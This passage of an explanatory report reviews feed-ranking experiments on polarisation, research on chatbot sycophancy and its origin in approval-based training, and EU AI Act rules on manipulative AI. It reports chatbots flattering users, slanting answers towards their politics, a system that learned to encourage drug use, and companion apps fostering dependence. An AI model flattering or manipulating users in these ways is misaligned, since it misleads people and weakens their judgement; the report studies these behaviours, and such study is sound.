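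Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had disclosed thousands of internal documents, criticised the timing of the chronological test. She argued that thousands of users had joined very large groups before the autumn of 2020, and that posts from those groups would have flooded a chronological feed too (Stars and Stripes, 2023). If so, some effects of the earlier ranking persisted after the experiment removed it.

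Three months may also be too short to show whether small effects build up. According to the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the Meta experiments found effects on affective polarisation of less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a national rise of 1.1. An effect of 0.03 that built up every three months would reach 1.1 in about nine years, but these experiments cannot distinguish that from an effect that stays negligible. The institute's researcher still sees other reasons to doubt that social media has contributed much to American polarisation.

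### Switching X's ranking on and off

X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so researchers can compare them without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some people kept the feed they already used, and others had to switch. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

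Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed shifted opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

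Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on the opinions of the 3,759 people who had been using it. This group was three times as large as the other, so a reversal of the same size would almost certainly have shown up. Affective polarisation did not change in either group.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked one contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts could then appear in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the ranking off therefore still follows many of the accounts it led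 them to.

Gauthier and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, because nobody in the experiment switched the ranking on and then off again. People who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it over the ranked default, and they tended to be older, better educated and keener on hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but personality differences could still matter. For many of these users, the experiment was probably not their first exposure to the ranked feed.

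The finding that polarisation did not change applies to feelings about the parties. Republicans and independents appear to have moved to the right while Democrats hardly moved, although the sample was too small to be sure. If that is correct, issue polarisation increased, because the parties' supporters ended up further apart on these issues.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Turning a feed's ranking on or off changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, that changed only participants' exposure to hostile political posts. A browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political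 violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the change.

The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. During the last seven days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group, which cut exposure to them by 91%. It added about 11 hostile posts a day to the feeds of another group, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own comparison group with unaltered feeds.

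People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer, and people who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero, but opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In short surveys placed in the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 with fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 with more. The effect on emotions had disappeared by the time of the survey after the experiment.

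This is the clearest evidence that a feed's content can change how people feel about their opponents. But Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. They also asked about feelings the day after the experiment, so they could not tell how long the effect lasts.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which they had chosen through a competition among researchers.

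| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
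| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own side. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not change significantly, even among people who got the extra news.

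The polarisation result is weak evidence on its own. The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes, and with ten independent tests there is a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result even if the rankings had no effect. But all five rankings shifted polarisation in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

The claim in the paper's subtitle that polarisation can be reduced "without sacrificing engagement" is only partly right. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experience, so this combination looks the most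 promising of the five.

### What users come to think of one another

A feed can also distort people's picture of what others think. William Brady and colleagues tested this during the eight weeks around the 2024 American election on Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly gave 2,000 users a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed, which made toxic posts and very frequent posters less prominent (Northwestern University, *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*, 2026).

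Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Users of the ranked feed came to see people in their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. The ranking therefore changed perceived polarisation, but it did not significantly change what users themselves posted, liked or shared.

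Simulated feeds have produced stronger effects. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants, in which engagement ranking led people to overestimate how normal it was to post moralising and emotional political content, which made them more inclined to post it themselves. Saying one would post something is easier than posting it in front of real followers, so the Bluesky result is probably a better guide to behaviour over two months. A "bridging" ranking in the simulated studies also misled people, who underestimated how common some of this content was.

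### How the results fit together

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Political opinions | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched off | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
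| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | Not a main outcome | 2.1 points warmer towards the other side |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | Not a main outcome | Gap between the parties 1.5 points narrower |

The lasting effect of following new accounts could explain why removing the ranking had so little effect on both Facebook and X. It would also support Haugen's objection. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarised. Leaving removes the posts of followed accounts as well as the ranking, so it should have more effect than changing the order of posts.

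The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, whereas Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts made up about 7% of what the median American user saw on Facebook in 2020. A ranking has more opportunity to influence political opinions when more of the posts it ranks are political. X's ranking also favoured one side, so the shift to the right might not occur on a platform that promotes both sides equally, or on X itself once the company changes its software.

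Changing the order of a feed changes several kinds of content at once. Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility but more politics and more content from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these changes may have cancelled each other out. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all hostile posts and nothing else. On X, a chronological feed would still contain hostile posts from the accounts a user follows. The experiments that found no effect on partisan feeling therefore do not contradict the ones that targeted hostile content.

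It is less obvious why X's ranking could change opinions without changing feelings about the parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisan feelings are too rigid to shift in a few weeks. After decades of elections, people may have firmer feelings about Democrats and Republicans than about a new criminal investigation or a distant war. A post can also argue for tighter borders without mentioning the other party. The posts that Piccardi and colleagues moved often attacked opponents, so they were more likely to affect how people felt about those opponents.

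None of these experiments could measure how a ranking changes what people post across a whole platform. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from engagement ranking which posts will spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. If politicians learn that insults spread further and begin to post more of them, users with a chronological feed will see the insults too, so a comparison between users with different feeds will miss the effect. The argument is plausible and the effect could matter more than anything in the table, but testing it would require changing the ranking for a whole platform or community.

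### Missing participants, missing phones and self-reports

In the longest experiment, by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension, but 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 answered the final survey. People left all the groups at similar rates, so the comparison between groups is less likely to be biased. But those who stayed may respond differently from those who left. The sample also leaned Democratic (62%).

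The browser extensions worked only on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones, where participants presumably still saw the ordinary rankings. The experiments may therefore have underestimated the effect of changing the whole feed. People who do much of their scrolling on a computer may also not be typical users.

The main results also rely on self-reports. A feeling thermometer records how people say they feel about the other party, not whether they would help a neighbour who supports it. Gauthier and colleagues relied on most participants to report whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and 85% said they mostly or always had. Among the smaller group whose settings the researchers could see, the figure was 89%.

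*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) argues that each way of running such experiments involves a trade-off, and that open platforms such as Bluesky offer a new option because independent researchers can change the ranking. The trade-off in Brady's experiment was that its users leaned left, which makes the results harder to apply elsewhere.

### A small effect on many people

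An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is too small for anyone to notice in a friend, but it could still matter across a large platform. Suppose hostility among 100 million users follows a normal distribution, and the most hostile 10% count as "very hostile". If everyone's hostility then fell by 0.027 standard deviations, the number of very hostile users would drop by about 470,000, from 10 million to about 9.5 million.

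Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point reduction with the long-term rise in American affective polarisation, which has averaged 0.6 points a year, and conclude that the new rankings reversed about two and a half years of it. The comparison helps convey the size of the effect, but another six months would not necessarily reverse as much again, because the researchers suspect that the effect on individuals had already levelled off. If so, any further reduction would have to come from elsewhere, such as users sharing less divisive posts with one another or politicians changing what they write.

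Other methods have larger effects on fewer people. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which measures to reduce partisan hostility, mostly one-off, narrowed the gap in warmth by 5.4 points on average. There are serious doubts about how long such effects last and how many people these methods could reach, whereas a platform can apply a new ranking to all its users at once and leave it running.

### Redesigning the feed

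The experiments give more support to changing the criteria for ranking posts than to abolishing ranking. The chronological feeds in the Meta experiments contained more untrustworthy content and did not measurably reduce polarisation. Some laws require large platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46% of Americans said they preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred ranked ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred ranked feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

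Rankings that reduce hostility or add reliable news have a better but short record. They may also reduce engagement less than expected. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. After the election, Brady's participants enjoyed Bluesky more with the diversified feed than with engagement ranking. But Facebook lost active time in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, so companies cannot count on maintaining engagement.

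The harder objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as hostile. Piccardi and colleagues included "opposition to bipartisanship" among the eight attitudes they looked for, yet refusing to compromise can be a legitimate political position. Moral outrage may be the right response to a real abuse, and ranking it lower could protect whoever committed the abuse. Requiring a post to show four of the eight attitudes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but a company or government could use the same software to reduce criticism.

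Letting users choose their own ranking would partly answer this objection. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* announces that some team members are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that would offer Bluesky users a variety of such feeds. But the people who choose a less hostile feed may be those who were already least hostile, and the feed could affect them differently than it affects people randomly assigned to it.

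## Whether chatbots reinforce their users' opinions

A social media feed can only rank what other people have posted, so it usually contains something its user dislikes. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user and can agree with all of them. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, so agreeing with a correct claim does not count.

### Why training on approval produces agreement

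Developers often build the reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, by asking people to pick the better of two answers to the same message. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their training, explains how this can lead to sycophancy. If people tend to prefer answers that confirm their views, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. The chatbot then learns to agree whether or not the user is right.

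The last step, training the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, can turn a slight preference for sycophantic answers into a strong tendency to give them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are more common among the highest-scoring answers than among all answers. Suppose 30 of a chatbot's 100 possible answers are sycophantic, but 5 of the 10 with the highest scores are. Training the chatbot to answer like its top 10 raises the share of sycophantic answers from 30% to 50%.

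Mrinank Sharma and colleagues provided early evidence for this explanation. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that they found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, and that human preference data tended to favour answers that matched users' views over accurate ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at three collections of such data and found a weaker pattern.

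| Who chose between the answers | Chose the more agreeable answer | Answers equally agreeable | Chose the less agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers picking the more helpful answer | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Users voting on a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Raters in five countries, in a project on diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, voters on the public website still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while raters in the five-country project slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Training on human approval therefore need not produce much sycophancy, and the amount depends a lot on who rates the answers and what the developers ask them to judge.

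Personalisation had the largest effect of anything Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation containing somebody else's personal details also raised it, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly. The effect may depend on the task. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate, and found that personalisation's effect on a model's independence varied with the model's role.

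### An echo chamber for one person

Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, argue that a sycophantic chatbot can amplify one person's beliefs with no group involved. The user's messages shape the chatbot's answers, and the answers shape what the user believes and types next. They think a social media feed, by contrast, mostly influences its user without being influenced in return. This overstates the difference, since a ranked feed also responds to clicks, but a chatbot can respond within seconds to the exact idea a person has just expressed.

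Some people have developed delusions during intensive chatbot use. Au Yeung and colleagues stress that the evidence so far is mainly press reports and individual cases, and that nobody has established that the chatbots caused the delusions.

United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a perfectly rational person grows more and more confident of a false idea because a sycophantic chatbot keeps affirming it. This can happen even if the chatbot says nothing false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) treat sycophancy as something that biases which evidence people see.

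Suppose, for example, that a woman is trying to discover a hidden rule for sequences of numbers. She suspects that the numbers must rise by two, but in fact any rising sequence is allowed. Ten of the possible sequences fit her idea, and 100 fit the real rule. A sycophantic chatbot shows her one of the ten. If she assumes that it picked at random from everything the rule allows, she will think this sequence ten times as likely under her rule (1 in 10) as under the broader one (1 in 100). If she first thought the two rules equally likely, she will be 91% sure of her idea after one such example and 99% sure after two. An example picked at random from the 100 would have refuted her idea nine times out of ten.

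In Batista and Griffiths's experiment with a puzzle of this kind, people who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds. But the woman in the example goes wrong only because she doesn't know how the chatbot chooses sequences. If she knew that it always picked them to fit her idea, she would learn nothing from them, and her confidence would stay at even odds.

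A sycophantic chatbot is closer to Nguyen's epistemic bubble, in which relevant voices are merely missing, than to an echo chamber. A chatbot and its user are not a community, so the user has no fellow members to disappoint by changing their mind. The chatbot also has no standing reason to discredit rival sources, and most users still hear other opinions elsewhere. It could become more like an echo chamber if it endorsed a user's suspicions about doctors or newspapers.

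The lack of a group also matters for polarisation, because a partisan community pulls its members towards the same position, while a sycophantic chatbot encourages each user in whatever they already think. Two people with unrelated eccentric theories could both become more certain of them without political camps moving apart.

### Experiments on opinions and decisions

Users can get one-sided answers by asking one-sided questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 Americans researched disputed questions, such as whether to cancel student debt, with either a search engine or a chatbot. Both systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. Search engine users averaged 1.5% on a measure of how far their queries favoured their existing views, while chatbot users averaged 15% to 16%. In a second experiment, a chatbot biased towards users' opinions made their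 questions more one-sided.

In the first experiment, the neutral chatbot did not measurably change participants' reported opinions, and the essays they wrote afterwards were no more one-sided than those of search engine users. But chatbot users had a stronger preference for a new article that supported their side. On a five-point scale, they agreed with it 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with an opposing article, while the difference for search engine users was 0.8 points. The technology is now dated, but people still reveal their opinions in how they phrase a question.

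Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, tested the effect of sycophancy in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, participants in the first experiment discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to validate participants' views and another to question them, and gave a third no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

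*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly affect how extreme attitudes were.

The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. A chatbot that supplied facts for the user's side made attitudes more extreme than one that supplied facts against it, but without facts, it made no difference whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed. Validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Participants also considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased, so they would have had little reason to correct for the validation.

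Sycophancy can also affect private disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers' 2025 preprint also describes a test on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the test included only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster, so any disagreement with the forum would look like sycophancy.

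In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. The Decoder reports that neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that an answer came from an AI weakened the influence of sycophantic answers.

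Both chatbots in that experiment had special instructions, and nobody thought the conflict over alone, so the result shows what sycophancy adds but not how an ordinary chatbot affects someone who would otherwise have consulted nobody. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made that comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave each of about 1,500 American adults ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to save, how much money to give a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. One chatbot imitated ordinary consumer chatbots, and another had extra instructions to make people feel confident in their leaning.

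| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's points that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the choices of people leaning in opposite directions (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of that benefit, but the gap was still no wider than when people decided alone. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

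Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to take their side and discount the support accordingly, so lukewarm agreement gives them a reason for doubt. Participants could then use the information that remained, and their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly, which is consistent with this explanation. The woman with the number puzzle could not discount the chatbot's support in this way because she did not know that it was choosing examples to suit her.

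Very few of the tasks involved party politics, and people may revise a savings plan more readily than a view on abortion. But uninstructed GPT-4o also did not make attitudes to gun control more extreme, which supports the same conclusion. Sycophancy does reinforce people's existing views, but ordinary chatbots seem to offset this with other information, at least in a single conversation. These experiments could not detect an effect that builds up over months.

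In a small experiment, people changed their position about as often with a chatbot that reinforced their view as with a balanced one. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps the environment. Of those whose chatbot opposed them, 59% changed their stated position, compared with 33% for a reinforcing chatbot and 31% for a balanced one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The measure recorded whether people changed position, so it would have missed anyone who became more certain of the view they already held.

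Participants then debated the same topic with a person who disagreed with them. Those who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their replies, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the opposing one. An agreeable chatbot may therefore make people more agreeable for at least the next ten minutes.

### Princeton's audit of ChatGPT before the midterms

Researchers configured the chatbots in all these experiments. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) instead examined the answers that users received in their own accounts. From 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, a team at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did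 not pass this on to ChatGPT.

A browser extension sent prepared questions to ChatGPT through each person's account. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, whom to vote for and local election news. The extension asked each question twice with memory on, so that ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations, and twice with memory off. The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, and some differences in slant arise by chance.

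Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). They saw the four answers in random order and did not know which had used memory. The ratings of an answer with memory and one without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points) more than the ratings of two answers without memory did.

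With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own side by 0.10 standard deviations on average. If the answers to Democrats and Republicans moved equally far, they would end up about 0.2 standard deviations apart, or roughly a sixth of a point. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

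Some answers shifted much further than the average. With memory off, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. An Ohio Republican worried about prescription drug costs received an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. This shift towards the user's party made the answer more balanced rather than more partisan.

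These results are preliminary, and the Algorithms+Elections Project warns that the numbers may change. The audit measured answers rather than people's opinions, so it cannot establish whether the slant influenced what anyone thought or how they voted. It may also understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users, because chatbots can often see a user's name and approximate location even without memory, and because prepared questions leave out any slant that people introduce through their own wording.

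*AI Pandering* (2026), an audit with simulated users, found much stronger adaptation. Language models played people with various political views and had longer conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. With different users, they also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources, especially when users had extreme views. Chatbots may adapt more to opinions a user expresses in the conversation than to facts stored in memory, but simulated users may also reveal their politics more plainly than real ones.

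Agreeable chatbots can also affect public debate when people use them to write posts. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares AI-assisted replies with human ones. AI-assisted replies reinforced the shared position when both people were in the same political camp, and moved modestly towards the other camp's position when they were not. The reinforcement was larger overall, so the discussion became more ideologically polarised, but it also became more civil. The analysis covers what people posted, which may differ from what they believed.

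### Chatbots that challenge their users

With different instructions, the same models can weaken beliefs. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments, with 2,193 Americans, on why GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories in the 2024 experiment. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot argued against it. The researchers removed or changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

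The chatbot still reduced belief when participants knew in advance that it would try to change their minds, when the exchange was presented as a debate, and when its answers were half as long. It also worked when it was told to inform instead of persuade, and when people received a single tailored message instead of a conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the chatbot was told to persuade without facts or evidence. Costello and colleagues conclude that a human with the same evidence might do just as well.

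This agrees with the finding that one-sided facts made political attitudes more extreme. In both cases people responded to evidence, and the chatbot's selection of evidence determined which way their opinions moved.

Some people harden their opinions when a chatbot disagrees with them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou et al., 2025), 336 people discussed American defence spending with chatbots that used the same facts but appealed to different values. On average, people moved towards their chatbot's position. But a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for cuts, and more than half of liberals who talked to the one arguing for increases, hardened their original position. This was a small exploratory study of one issue, so the size of the backlash is uncertain.

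A chatbot can also reduce hostility without changing anyone's position. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, chatbots posing as Democrats or Republicans did this by taking a side that was unexpected for their supposed party. Among Republicans, the effect was significant only when a supposed Democrat agreed with them.

Agreement is therefore not polarising in itself, and can even reduce hostility if it seems to come from an opponent. The effects mostly faded within weeks, except that in the follow-up survey, people whose own side had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party on the issue.

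### What users enjoy and what moderates them

Participants found the conversations that reduced hostility less satisfying. Compared with talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, they rated their satisfaction 0.28 points lower on a five-point scale when the chatbot was from the opposing party and agreed, and 0.80 points lower when it was from their own party and disagreed. They were also less willing to have similar discussions again. Yet their own contributions, measured by features such as how fully they responded and explained themselves, were no worse and in some cases better.

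People also preferred agreement in other experiments. They rated the quality of the sycophantic chatbot's advice on personal conflicts about 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Participants in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues preferred validating chatbots to disagreeable ones. Song and colleagues found that people trusted the opposing chatbot least, although it changed the most minds. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings could therefore make it worse at correcting users.

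But users do not seem to want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. This is compatible with the other results, because people can prefer an agreeable chatbot to a disagreeable one without preferring an even more agreeable one. The 102 other models they tested all favoured the user's side, but had not become more sycophantic since 2024.

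Validation made the political conversations enjoyable, while the selection of facts made attitudes more extreme. Developers might therefore reduce the conflict by making chatbots that are friendly but still present the evidence against the user's view. The ordinary chatbot in the decision experiment came close to this. It flattered people in all 30 tasks, but 38% of the points it raised went against their leaning, and people's choices moved closer together.

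Challenging users' opinions may be harder on political topics, where participants thought chatbots that questioned them were highly biased. A company that presented unwelcome facts could lose those users to a competitor that omitted such facts.

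## Laws against manipulating or exploiting users

Competition may reward companies whose chatbots flatter users or discourage them from leaving, so lawmakers have begun to set limits. The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, and the European Commission proposed two more laws in the autumn of 2026. California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots, and China has drafted rules for them. Most of these rules protect children better than adults. A good test is whether any of them would help a lonely adult whose companion app pleads with them not to leave.

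### Two bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act includes one ban on manipulation and another on exploiting vulnerability. Each ban has several conditions and covers only practices that meet all of them, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

| Condition | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
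| Effect on behaviour | It aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so, by weakening people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise would not have | It aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so |
| Harm | Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the manipulation ban applies even if nobody meant to manipulate users, despite the word "purposefully" in the ban's wording. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) include in the ban systems that learn manipulative techniques in training. A company could therefore be liable for a system like the simulated therapist that learned to encourage drug use in vulnerable users without being told to.

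The technique need not be hidden either, since the Act's preamble covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. This is closer to Klenk's view of manipulation than to the view that manipulation is hidden influence.

The effect on behaviour must go beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A chatbot that openly argues for a policy with accurate facts should therefore be allowed, however many people it convinces. For the manipulation ban, an investigator must also show that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. Investigators can rarely prove this for one person, but an experiment can show it for a group.

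The exploitation ban is easier to apply in one respect, because it can apply even when no one's ability to make an informed decision was weakened. It could therefore cover a lender who openly tells desperate borrowers why they are seeing a loan advert.

### Whether loneliness and grief count

The exploitation ban protects people only if their vulnerability comes from one of the listed sources. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a specific social or economic situation. The Commission's guidelines add that passing circumstances can count, such as temporary unemployment or too much debt.

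The guidelines exclude "grievances or loneliness" because anyone may experience them, and "grievances" probably means grief. A lonely 80-year-old might still qualify because of age, and a long-term mental illness might count as a disability. But this ban would not protect a healthy 50-year-old man whose wife has just died, even from a system built to find widowers.

That is a sensible reason not to treat all adults as a protected group, but a ban on targeting people because they are grieving would not treat all adults that way. The guidelines leave open the possibility that exploiting loneliness breaks the manipulation ban, but that ban has more conditions to prove.

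According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A court could read "social situation" more broadly and include someone who has lost their only companion.

### Significant harm, and who has enforced the bans

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The guidelines consider how severe and lasting it is and how many people it affects, and small harms can add up. One example in the guidelines is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which could contribute to suicidal behaviour. The Commission therefore thinks the manipulation ban can apply to companion apps. But a regulator would need evidence of serious harm, and the trials so far have found modest average effects on attachment and no clear damage to people's emotional health.

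Evans and Nance explain in *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* that the bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and that companies risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. Regulators could impose these fines from August 2025, but none had announced a penalty under either ban by the end of that year.

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million under data protection law because it had no valid legal basis for processing users' data and did not check their ages. The authority did not have to decide whether Replika manipulated anyone. Data protection law may often be easier for regulators to use than laws against manipulation, since they can establish how a company handles data from its documents, but have to prove psychological harm person by person or by experiment.

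### The Digital Fairness Act

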